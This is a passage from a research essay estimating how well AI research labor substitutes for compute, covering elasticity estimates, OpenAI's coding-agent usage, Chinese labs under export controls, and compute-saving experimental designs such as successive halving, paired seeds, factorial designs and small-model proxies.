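K_train is the compute a company uses to train its models. If σ is zero, each researcher needs a fixed number of near-frontier experiments, so compute per employee has to grow in proportion to K_train regardless of prices. This version gives an estimate of −0.10 for σ. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

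Both estimates are imprecise. Allowing for errors in the underlying data, the 95% range is roughly 1.3 to 3.9 for the compute version and −0.9 to 0.7 for the experiments version. The value of 0.7 that forecasters have borrowed from manufacturing is at the very top of the range for the experiments version.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different samples and methods.

| Variation | σ, compute version | σ, experiments version |
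|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Adjusted price of compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Wages predicted from local pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The last row deals with a problem of cause and effect. A breakthrough that made researchers more productive could raise both their wages and the compute each of them used, and this would look like substitution. Whitfill and Wu therefore predicted relative prices from local pay for skilled workers, which breakthroughs at one AI company should hardly affect.

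The paper describes its results as similar throughout, but a σ of 0.89 is below one and a σ of 2.58 is above it. At 0.89, labor and compute are complements, and with the weight α at 0.5, the pace of progress can't exceed about 325 times today's. The adjustment behind the 0.89 estimate seems to assume that algorithms double in efficiency every eight months, so the price of useful compute falls much faster than the rental price of chips. But it seems to leave out that better algorithms also increase the amount of useful compute per employee. Judging from the average trends implied by the two estimates, correcting both the price and the quantity would give a σ of roughly 1.5.

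### Why the versions disagree

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on it, so compute must be a good substitute for labor.

Near-frontier experiments, however, became more expensive. If the price of compute halves relative to wages while the largest training runs grow fourfold, one experiment at that scale costs twice as many hours of a researcher's pay. Experiments then take a larger share of spending if companies keep buying about as many per researcher, because each one costs more. This is what happens with complements. The rise in spending on chips is therefore consistent with compute and labor being either substitutes or complements.

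Whitfill and Wu point out that if the compute version were correct, adding K_train to the equation should not change the slope, but the slope fell from 2.58 to −0.10. This would be strong evidence for the experiments version if they had separate data on research compute. Instead, they assumed that every company in every year spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute, which is the ratio the news site The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024.

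As a result, K equals K_train divided by three throughout the data, so the same numbers appear on both sides of the second equation and cancel, leaving only a relationship between headcount, relative prices and training compute. The estimate of −0.10 means that, for a given amount of training compute, companies had about 1% more staff when wages were 10% higher relative to compute, which is weak evidence about experiments. Errors in the training figures also enter both sides, which could lower the slope even if the compute version were correct. Whitfill and Wu warn that the experiments estimate could be badly wrong, because their data in effect hold the number of near-frontier experiments constant.

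The other data are rough too. The headcounts include sales and operations staff. Wages are reliable for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI in 2016–18, where they come from company accounts, but the rest come from sources such as job advertisements and visa records. Training compute is the total for a company's known models, and a year without a major release repeats the previous year's figure. This method puts the cost of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 at roughly $30 million, but the company reportedly spent $1 billion. The undercount wouldn't affect the estimate of σ if it were by the same factor every year, but it could if the factor changed over time.

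### Short run or long run?

The compute estimate is probably closer to a long-run elasticity than a short-run one, even though year-to-year changes usually reflect short-run substitution. Compute kept getting cheaper for a decade, and companies could anticipate this and had years to change their methods.

The estimate may also be too high. Neither version removes changes that affected all companies at once, so anything else that made compute more useful counts as substitution. For example, the discovery of scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more compute, gave companies a reason to buy chips almost regardless of wages.

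Companies were also moving toward methods that used more compute, whereas abundant AI labor would require them to move toward methods that use less. The two economists acknowledge that σ may change over time. If it falls as labor grows, an intelligence explosion could start while σ is above one and die out once it drops below one. The estimate of σ for 2020 onwards is lower than for the whole period, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

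### Fewer frontier experiments, steady progress

In the Forethought note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson doubts that near-frontier experiments are the input that matters. He argues that these experiments have become much scarcer as the largest training runs have grown, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

Cunningham and colleagues cite growth rates that fit the first half of this argument. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At those rates, the number of frontier-sized training runs the stock could support falls by 18–34% a year.

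Suppose a company's near-frontier experiments fell to a tenth of their previous number while its staff grew a hundredfold. With α at 0.5, its research effort would fall by 90% if σ were near zero and by 55% if σ were 0.7. If progress stayed steady under those conditions, labor and near-frontier experiments would probably not be strong complements.

Defenders of the bottleneck view can reply that researchers needed near-frontier experiments less as they got better at extrapolating from smaller runs. This would explain the steady progress, but it would also substantially weaken their case, because better extrapolation is a compute-saving method, and abundant labor might produce more such methods.

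A stronger reply is that much of the progress came from scale. Some innovations, including the Transformer, save proportionally more compute in larger models, so the same innovations saved more as companies built larger models. These gains would stop in a lab with a fixed stock of chips. It is also hard to establish that progress was steady. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because some cover only small models or the main phase of training, while others cover the whole process.

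With a fixed stock of chips, the largest runs could not keep using more compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run would at least stop falling. That number would grow only if the lab stopped testing ideas on ever more capable models and instead used better algorithms to reduce the compute needed for experiments at a given level of capability.

### Salaries against chips

The Information also reported that OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries in 2024. If a company minimizes cost, compute's share of research spending equals α, which helps determine the ceiling. But the share depends heavily on what counts as research compute and pay. Denain and Wu's broader figures imply about $4.5 billion for everything except final training runs. Whitfill and Wu assume that salary makes up 40% of total compensation at AI companies, which would raise the cost of OpenAI's staff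 to $1.75 billion.

| Research compute | Cost of staff | Compute's share | Ceiling on progress if σ is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.7 billion | 59% | 3.5 times today's pace |
| $1 billion | $1.75 billion | 36% | 11 times |
| $4.5 billion | $0.7 billion | 87% | 1.4 times |
| $4.5 billion | $1.75 billion | 72% | 2.2 times |

All four rows describe the same company in the same year, and all include staff who do no research. For a later period, August to December 2025, Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* puts OpenAI's inference compute at $4 billion and its staff compensation at $1 billion, but that inference served customers rather than research.

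Market prices may also differ from what labor and compute cost a company. OpenAI and Anthropic were doubling or tripling their staff every year, and new employees take time to recruit, train and manage. Some compute came through partnerships, such as Amazon's investment in Anthropic, where the price may not have been the market rate. Companies may also buy chips now to prepare for automated research later. In any of these cases, spending shares no longer equal α, and the regression slope no longer equals σ.

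### Dividing chips between researchers and experiments

Once AI systems do all the research labor, a lab chooses its mix of labor and compute by dividing its own chips. If each unit of inference compute yields n hours of labor, the cost-minimizing ratio of inference compute K_inf to experimental compute K is

K_inf/K = ((1−α)/α)^σ · n^(σ−1)

A rise in n has two effects on this choice. Each chip can now run more researchers, which is a reason to use more chips to run researchers. But the lab also has more labor than before, which makes extra experiments more valuable. When σ is below one, the second effect is stronger.

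If n rises a hundredfold, the ratio of inference to experimental compute falls by three quarters if σ is 0.7 and rises fourfold if σ is 1.3. A lab that began with 20% of its chips running AI researchers would end up with 6% in the first case and 50% in the second. At Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 2.58, the ratio would rise about 1,400-fold, and the lab would use almost all its chips to run AI researchers.

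### Coding agents at OpenAI

OpenAI has published more than most companies about how its researchers use AI. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report that the company's median researcher generated over 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* puts the increase at 56-fold, the largest of any department.

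OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the tenth who used the most were using more than $7,000. These figures are at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which are probably higher than its own costs. In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers used up to $23,000 a day.

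For comparison, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the salary of a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic at about $350,000 a year, or $1,400 per working day. So the median researcher's agents cost a bit less than half as much as a junior colleague, and the heaviest user's agents cost about 16 times as much.

In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson describes a pace that would multiply use 64-fold in six months. We could not infer σ from this growth, or even from a hundredfold rise in inference's share of research compute over the same period. If the ratio of inference to experimental compute had risen 64-fold, the formula would give a σ of about 2.8 with a tenfold rise in n, and about 1.9 with a hundredfold rise.

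The main reason is that the formula assumes AI can do all of a lab's research labor both before and after the change. But OpenAI's agents were still taking on new kinds of work. In January researchers mostly used them to write code. By August they also used them heavily for technical help and for monitoring training runs, though hardly at all for high-level planning. If agents could do 1% of a lab's research labor at first and 50% six months later, inference use would rise 50-fold with no change in n, even if σ were zero and every hour of labor needed a fixed amount of experimental compute.

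The growth in use also reflects agents replacing or assisting people, which is different from replacing experiments. The number of experiments per researcher who ran any reached a record in August. Plentiful labor may have created more ideas to test, as expected if labor and compute are complements, but OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

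The fastest growth was also not obviously caused by a fall in the cost of labor. Daily use per median researcher stayed at around $150 from June into July, then rose to about $600 by late August. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, guesses that researchers had just gained access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. A more capable model can do tasks that no number of weaker ones could, which changes α as well as n.

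To estimate σ, we would need to know how research compute was split between agents and experiments over a period when agents got cheaper but their range of tasks stayed the same, and token counts don't show that split.

New security rules at OpenAI created a small natural experiment with near-frontier compute. On August 7, the company restricted work on Astra to more secure environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed. The chips assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other experiments to run when the frontier model was hard to use. Those experiments may have been much less valuable, though, because OpenAI already had the chips and had reason to run even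 mediocre experiments rather than leave them idle.

### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so Chinese laboratories have less compute than they would otherwise buy. Their researchers also cost less. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. If scarce compute leads to compute-saving methods, Chinese laboratories should be a good place to find them.

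In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) combined. But Acemoglu's model predicts only a modest response to such a gap. If one laboratory has ten times as much labor per unit of compute as another, σ is 0.7 and there is no state dependence, its methods should eventually favor compute-augmenting technology twice as strongly as the other's.

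DeepSeek is the usual example of such a response. It developed a design that reduces the memory a model needs while running, and a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and speculatively guesses that OpenAI's earlier o1 took ten times as many. However, DeepSeek built R1 after o1, when it knew that such a model was possible. An efficient model also doesn't imply efficient research, since a laboratory could run an enormous number of experiments to find a design that takes little compute to train.

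In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI weighs the wider evidence and doubts that laboratories with little compute innovate faster. These laboratories have more reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of compute, and they lose less when a run fails. But companies with plenty of compute can test more ideas and pay for the best researchers, and two of them, Google and OpenAI, produced the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch AI concedes that these inventions may not have needed much compute. The argument is about who innovates most, so it leaves open whether scarce compute changes the kind of innovation.

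How companies divide their research compute is a more direct clue. By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent more on experiments and other development for each dollar of final training runs than Zhipu did, and nearly three times as much as MiniMax. We would expect this if the Chinese companies had learned to manage with fewer experiments, or if they had copied methods that other companies had already tested. Three companies are far too few to distinguish between these explanations.

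Copying can save compute. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. The team used about half as much training compute, but its system scored 80.3% on a standard accuracy measure, while AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%.

Laboratories can also train models on the outputs of a stronger model, which is loosely called distillation. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of distilling its Claude models. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes training several times more efficient, which would narrow a tenfold gap in compute without closing it. Because somebody must first use the compute to build the stronger model, distillation helps a laboratory that is behind but would do much less for the leader in a software intelligence explosion.

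The export controls are not a very clean natural experiment. Chinese companies can rent foreign chips through the cloud or obtain smuggled ones, and some would have had less compute than American companies anyway. Many Chinese companies also publish their models and methods, while the leading American companies keep theirs secret, so we see more of the Chinese techniques for saving compute. A better test would compare how much experimental compute Chinese and American laboratories needed per improvement before and after 2022. Nobody seems to have done this, and hardly any laboratory besides the Allen Institute publishes the necessary figures.

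### Trials and surveys

Cunningham and colleagues propose randomized trials and manager surveys, which would measure substitution more directly. To make the trials cheaper, they suggest using AI agents in place of human labor, so that a company could vary the agents' budgets without moving people between teams. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomized trials.

In the survey, two of the managers' answers are enough to find σ if doubling both inputs would double progress. Let g_L be the multiple of today's progress with twice the researchers and g_K the multiple with twice the compute. The CES function implies

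g_L^ρ + g_K^ρ = 1 + 2^ρ

The weight α cancels out. If managers expect doubling both inputs to produce less than double the progress, for example because people duplicate one another's work, we can first use that answer to correct the other two.

Small errors in managers' answers would greatly change the estimate of σ. If managers expect 1.5 times as much progress from doubling researchers, an answer of 1.18 for doubling compute implies that σ is about 0.45, while an answer of 1.33 implies that it is about one. Few managers could tell those two cases apart. The answers 1.5 and 1.18 would also give labor a weight of 68%. If the company spends more on compute than on staff, that weight would suggest that it wasn't minimizing cost at market prices.

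Larger increases in labor are more informative, so the table shows how much they raise progress when compute is fixed and α is 0.5.

| σ | 2× labor | 10× labor | 100× labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 |

If a trial doubled labor, research output would differ by only about 3% between a σ of 0.7 and a σ of one. That would be hard to detect, because some projects succeed and others yield nothing. With ten times the labor, the difference would be about 30%. Companies could afford a tenfold increase by using AI agents, but not by hiring. But a team that received ten times its usual agent budget for a month would mostly use it with its existing methods, so to measure the long-run elasticity, a company would have to keep teams' budgets unequal for much longer.

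## Experimental design: ways to learn more from each unit of compute

Company accounts can't yet show how well labor substitutes for compute in general, but researchers have measured several specific methods for getting answers with fewer chip-hours. These studies counted runs but not researchers' hours, so the labor each method requires is a matter of judgment.

### Stopping bad runs early

Suppose a lab wants to find the best of 64 settings for a training run. Under successive halving, it trains all 64 for 1/64 of the full length and drops the worse half. It trains the remaining 32 for 1/32 of the full length, drops half again, and continues until a single candidate gets a full run. Each of the seven rounds uses as much compute as one full run, so the search takes the compute of 7 full runs instead of 64. If the survivors resume where they paused instead of starting again, it takes the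 compute of 4.

The compute required grows slowly with the number of candidates, which would matter if automated researchers produced far more ideas. Searching 65,536 candidates, about a thousand times as many, would take as much compute as 17 full runs if training restarted in each round. But each candidate's first-round run would be 1/65,536 the length of a full run, which is probably too short to learn anything.

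*Faynt* (2026) describes a search of this kind for an AI that plays the video game Melee. At one model size, the search began with 16 settings and cut them to 8, 4, 2 and 1. That took 31 units of training, compared with the 80 needed to run all 16 to the end.

The method's weakness is that it discards candidates that look bad early but would have won. Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues (2025), in *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes*, measured this at Google using records of models that predict clicks on advertisements. They simulated searches over 256 candidates at a time. The best candidate always survived if they stopped halving at 32 and trained those fully, but that schedule uses a little under half the compute of training all 256. The reliable saving was therefore about twofold, compared with ninefold in the example with 64 settings. They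 also tried predicting how each run would end, but this did worse than using the same compute to keep more candidates, because the predictor needed complete runs to learn from.

Hyperband is a cruder protection against misleading early results. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains it as several halving searches side by side, some starting with many candidates and short runs, others with few candidates and long runs. It helps when nobody knows how soon the early results become trustworthy, though each extra search uses more compute.

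Early rankings of language models can also mislead because developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, toward the end of training. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimizers, the algorithms that make these adjustments, and found that the ranking of two optimizers could flip during this phase. A lab can give every short run its own complete learning-rate schedule, but then it has to restart the survivors each round and use as much compute as 7 full runs instead of 4. Even then, the results may not hold for longer training. The optimizer Muon was the best in shorter training, but two others overtook it when models trained on eight times the standard amount of data.

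Successive halving needs almost no extra labor, because an engineer can write the software once and reuse it. Labs therefore have good reason to use it even when researchers are expensive. Cheap labor would add little, except that researchers could look more closely at candidates before dropping them.

### Giving both methods the same luck

Two training runs of the same method give different results, because each starts from random weights and reads its data in a random order. A number called the seed determines both. If a lab compares two methods using the same seeds, some of the luck affects both methods equally and cancels out. With n pairs of runs, the variance of the average difference is

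2s²(1−c)/n

where s is the standard deviation of a single run and c is the correlation between paired runs. At c = 0.8 the variance is a fifth of what it would be with unrelated seeds, so the lab needs a fifth as many runs for the same precision. If c is zero the lab gains nothing, and if it is negative the comparison gets noisier.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 in a simulated economy where a government learns its tax policy. In one comparison of 44 runs, adding a basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing. Analyzing the same runs as if they were unrelated widened the interval to −0.097 to +0.018, which would have left the direction of the effect uncertain.

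Such correlations are less likely when training neural networks, because tiny differences grow. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes pairs of runs with identical seeds, where the only difference was that one weight was multiplied by 1.001 in one of the runs. After long training, the two networks disagreed in 5.14% of cases, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), changing a single bit of one weight produced a substantially different model. Any change worth testing disturbs training far more than that. The networks diverged much less in short runs, so shared seeds may be most useful for small, quick experiments.

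Sharing only part of the randomness helps a little. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured how much the final loss, a measure of prediction error, varied between runs of a language model with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when everything varied, 0.0076 when the runs shared a data order, and 0.0072 when they shared starting weights. Pairing runs by data order would therefore save roughly 14% of them, and pairing by starting weights roughly 23%. Each standard deviation comes from only five models, so the true savings could be quite different.

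The gain looks much larger when experiments start from an already trained model. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), seven pretrained models that differed only in their seed each went through fourteen rounds of fine-tuning, a short second phase of training. The pretraining seed explained 89.9% of the variation in results. If two fine-tuning methods responded to the starting model in the same way, comparing them on the same models could cut the number of runs about tenfold. The lab should still use several starting models, since a method may suit one by chance.

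Reusing seeds takes very little work, most of which is checking that paired runs match, for instance that they receive the same batches of data.

### Changing several things at once

A lab that wants to test seven changes to a training method could run the existing method four times and each change by itself four times, for 32 runs in total. A factorial design gives equally precise estimates from eight runs by combining several changes in most of them.

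| Run | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | on | on | on | off |
| 2 | on | off | off | off | off | on | on |
| 3 | off | on | off | off | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off | on | off | off | off |
| 5 | off | off | on | on | off | off | on |
| 6 | on | off | on | off | on | off | off |
| 7 | off | on | on | off | off | on | off |
| 8 | on | on | on | on | on | on | on |

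Each change is on in four runs and off in the other four, and its estimated effect is the difference between the two averages. Every other change is on in exactly two of the four runs with A on and two of the four with A off, so the other effects cancel. Both designs are equally precise because each compares one average of four runs with another. The factorial design needs fewer runs because every run counts toward all seven estimates.

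This works only if the changes don't affect one another much. In the table, D is on exactly when A and B are both on or both off. If A and B work better together than separately, some of that benefit will show up in the estimate of D's effect. Statisticians call this aliasing. *Causal inference of Plackett-Burman designs in applications* (2026) explains that in an eight-run design like this one, two effects are either completely separate or completely mixed together. Aliased effects can also cancel and hide a change that matters. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (Woods and Lewis, 2015) discusses this danger in its review of such designs.

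*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) applied a safer design to small language models. It tested five changes in 16 of their 32 possible combinations, with two seeds each, for a total of 32 runs. Testing one change at a time would have taken 96 runs to reach the same precision. The effects below are average changes in loss, where lower is better.

| Change | Average effect on loss |
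|---|---|
| Mixture of experts (each token uses only part of a larger network) | −0.098 |
| Muon optimizer | −0.051 |
| Replacing most attention layers with a cheaper kind of memory | −0.037 |
| Extra normalization | −0.019 |
| Gate on the attention output | +0.002 |

A lab that tested changes one at a time would have overestimated the gate. Adding it to the plain model lowered the loss by 0.019, as much as the extra normalization did on average, but across the combinations the gate had no useful effect.

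Some changes also altered one another's benefit by about 0.024, more than the average effect of normalization. Sengupta could measure these interactions because the 16-combination design separates the effects of pairs of changes from those of single changes. A design with eight combinations would have mixed these effects together, so it would still have detected the benefit of the mixture of experts but could have badly misjudged that of normalization.

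Interactions also occur in larger sets of improvements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured several of the field's advances one at a time. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency, but using the advances together produced a 7.9-fold improvement.

A lab can repair an ambiguous design with a few well-chosen extra runs. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested half of the 16 combinations of four components, then added the one predicted to be best based on those results.

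Factorial designs need more labor than early stopping or shared seeds do. Someone has to make the changes work together in the same code, in every combination the design calls for, and judge which interactions are plausible enough to worry about. Testing one change at a time lets people work separately, which may be part of why researchers still do it. Cheap labor would weaken that reason.

### Better measurement and fewer wasted runs

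Some experiments have almost no chance of answering their question. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) re-examines a study by Knopov that compared two training methods, with two runs of each, to show that their scores differed by less than 0.01. Given how much the runs varied, the study had only about a 3% chance of showing that. Even if the methods were identical, it would have needed 12 runs of each for an 80% chance. With a rough guess at the variation, the lab could have calculated this beforehand and either done all 24 runs or skipped the experiment.

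Good statistics can increase the compute an experiment needs, but they save compute by helping researchers choose fewer, better experiments and avoid building later work on a false result. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a fine-tuning project in which the variation between training runs was about twice the usual error bar, which reflects only the choice of test questions. A bigger test set shrinks that error bar but does not reduce the variation between runs.

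Existing runs can sometimes replace new ones. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating the noise in a benchmark from the last few checkpoints of a single run, because repeating a large run with new seeds takes too much compute. This estimate could miss the effect of a lucky seed that improves the whole run. Knopov and Shvai checked their formula on public collections of trained models, including one with up to a thousand networks, so they didn't have to train any new models.

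Checking for bugs is the most direct way to substitute labor for compute. Before the final runs, Sengupta found two faults. One let the model see the next token while predicting it, which produced a very low loss. This fault appeared only at certain model widths, so earlier tests on narrower models had missed it. The other caused training to fail when some internal scores became extremely small, and tracing it required replaying a saved batch of data. Either fault could have ruined many of the 32 runs.

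Nobody seems to have published how much compute AI labs lose to faults like these. If they lose a fifth, catching every fault before launch would equal having 25% more chips. Catching them mostly takes reading code and writing tests, so this saving should grow as labor gets cheaper.

### Small models as stand-ins

Experimenting on small models can save far more compute than any of these methods. Developers usually increase parameters and training tokens in proportion, so a model a tenth as large takes about a hundredth of the compute to train.

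There are several ways to use small models. The simplest is to rank the options on one small model and assume that the ranking will hold. A lab can also train models of several sizes and fit a scaling law, such as

loss = A/C^a + E

where C is training compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and A and a come from the fit. Extending the curve predicts how a method would do at full size. Hyperparameter transfer applies the same idea to settings such as the learning rate. Wen and colleagues tuned their optimizers on models of up to 520 million parameters and extrapolated the settings to 1.2 billion.

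Transferred settings are a good starting point for a search but may not be the best. In the *Faynt* search, the best learning rate was half the value transferred from another scale. Poor settings can also make a comparison between optimizers misleading. Wen and colleagues found that tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied training recipe made training up to twice as fast. They concluded that many optimizers with a reported twofold advantage had only been compared with a badly tuned baseline.

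*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public test of whether results from small models can be used to rank training datasets for larger ones. It covers 1,050 models, trained on 25 datasets at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds for each combination. For about 80% of dataset pairs, the dataset that was better at 150 million parameters was also better at 1 billion. Training a model at the smaller size takes about 2% of the compute, so a lab could rank all 25 datasets with roughly half the compute of one 1-billion-parameter run.

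Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws, and none led to better decisions than ranking datasets at a single model size with the same compute. The choice of metric mattered more. Small models' scores on hard tests hardly vary, but the probability they assign to the correct answer still rises with better data. With that probability as the metric, experiments using 0.01% of the target compute could identify the better dataset more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks, including two coding tests. On two mathematics tests, predictions from small models remained close to chance.

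Rankings can also depend on settings that seem unimportant. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared a dataset with a more strictly deduplicated version of it. Raising the learning rate slightly reversed their ranking. Each dataset has its own best learning rate, so a fair comparison seems to require tuning the rate separately for each one, which takes many more runs.

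Wang and colleagues found a method that needs less compute by analyzing a single training step. When the step is very small, the improvement depends almost entirely on how closely the training data match the target text. The terms that can reverse a ranking of datasets depend on the square of the step size, so they nearly vanish. They therefore trained the small models with a tiny learning rate, which gives reliable rankings even though the models themselves perform poorly. Across 23 datasets, the ranking from a 125-million-parameter model correlated above 0.95 with the ranking from carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter models. The mathematical analysis replaced many tuning runs, which is close to the substitution that forecasters hope for.

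Other rankings have failed to hold over much smaller increases in model size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a model with 35 million parameters did better with 36 repetitions of the same text than with 24, but at 80 million parameters, 24 was clearly better. By contrast, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports almost the same ranking of optimizers at 124 million and 210 million parameters, though the difference in size is small. Wen and colleagues covered a larger range and found that the advantage of the best optimizers shrank from 1.4-fold at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion.

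All these tests stop far below the size of leading models. The Olmo 3 team relied on runs with about one two-millionth of the compute of its main training phase, whereas the *DataDecide* result at 0.01% covers only a ten-thousandfold gap. The team may well have been right, but only large runs can confirm it. Confirmation takes a lot of compute even at modest sizes. *DataDecide* used about 820,000 GPU-hours, roughly an eighth of the compute that went into developing Olmo 3. Others can reuse its models, so the field has to do this work only once for each kind of question.

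### Gains that appear only at scale

The main limit on small experiments is that some methods are much more valuable in large models. Gundlach and colleagues looked for such methods among the advances of 2012 to 2023. They wanted to find out which advances were responsible for the efficiency gain over that period, since an earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient.

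They first took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Together, the advances they tested reduced it 7.9-fold, and adding published estimates for those they couldn't test brought the total to about 76-fold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

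They then trained three kinds of model at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters: a modern Transformer, a Transformer with older components, and an LSTM, the design that was common for language before the Transformer. The two Transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so the newer components gave about the same proportional gain at every size. The LSTM improved more slowly, needing about 8 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extended to the largest training runs of 2023, the curves imply a 352-fold advantage over the LSTM for even an early form of the Transformer.

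A second advance also depended on scale. In 2020 researchers published a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, and in 2022 others published a better rule. Switching to the newer rule gave a 3.7-fold gain in compute efficiency by 2023. The total gain, including smaller advances, is 3,360-fold. This advance and the first one account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

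The extrapolation is long, so small errors in the slopes would change the totals a lot. Researchers have put far more effort into tuning Transformers than LSTMs at large scale, so the LSTM might do better than its extrapolated curve. But the qualitative result is plausible and consistent with small-scale progress falling far short of the 22,000-fold estimate.

The 3,360-fold total implies progress of about 2.1-fold a year at the frontier, a little slower than the 2.5-fold that Cunningham and colleagues cite from the same research. Using the slower rate would raise the earlier rough estimate of e, the rate at which experiments get cheaper relative to automated labor, from 0.44 to about 0.55. Experiments would still be getting cheaper more slowly than labor.

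For a lab that relies on small experiments, the results are partly reassuring. The newer Transformer components kept their value as models grew, so small tests were a fair guide to them. But small tests can mislead about the rare advances that matter most. A small test would have favored the Transformer over the LSTM but greatly understated its advantage at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might even do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. A lab that tested only small models would discard those methods, just as successive halving discards configurations that improve slowly at first.

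More labor could reduce this risk. Researchers could test each idea at several sizes, look for gains that grow with size, and try to explain why they grow. Closer analysis might have improved the 2020 rule for dividing compute, for example. Later work traced the rule's errors to small models, to leaving some parameters out of the count, and to using the same warm-up period (the initial phase in which the learning rate rises) at every size. A careful reader of the original experiments could perhaps have caught at least the last two mistakes, using a few extra small runs to check.

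A fixed stock of chips would also make prediction easier in one respect, because a lab could keep comparing its predictions from small-scale experiments with results at the same full size and learn which kinds of prediction to trust.

### How much the savings could add up to

The headline savings from these methods can't be multiplied together, because the methods overlap. A factorial design and successive halving are to some extent alternatives, and a lab that already tests its ideas on tiny models has less left to save by stopping runs early. Many labs also already use some of these methods, especially the ones that take little labor. Cheap labor from AI agents would mainly expand the use of methods that need careful work, such as checking code, designing combined experiments and finding better ways to extrapolate, assuming the agents can choose and interpret experiments well.

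The total savings would then depend on the share of compute that these methods can't reduce. Suppose half of a lab's experimental compute goes to near-frontier runs that smaller runs can't replace, and better design cuts the rest tenfold. The lab would need 55% as much compute as before, which is equivalent to having 1.8 times as many chips. With σ at 0.7 and equal weights on labor and compute, that would raise the ceiling on the pace of progress from 5 to about 9 times today's. If only a tenth of the compute went to irreplaceable runs, the same methods would be equivalent to having 5.3 times as many chips. AI companies don't publish this split, and it would change as researchers learned which large runs they could do without.

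## Controlled tests: do AI agents economize on experimental compute?

Abundant AI labor will save compute only if AI agents are good at saving it. They could choose more informative experiments, design experiments that answer the same questions with less compute, or invent methods that need less of it. An agent may have one of these skills without the others. In 2026 several groups gave agents research problems and measured both their performance and how much compute they used.

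### Matching an expert with fewer chip-hours

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well AI models choose experiments. They wrote eight open-ended research tasks and keep them secret so that models can't train on them. They also published one unused task, in which the researcher must pick 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, including German and Zulu. The goal is for a very small language model trained on them to predict all nine languages as well as possible.

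The person or model taking the test only plans experiments and interprets the results. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it, so good programmers gain no advantage. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, an Nvidia chip, and can last up to 120 hours. Thinking doesn't count toward the compute budget.

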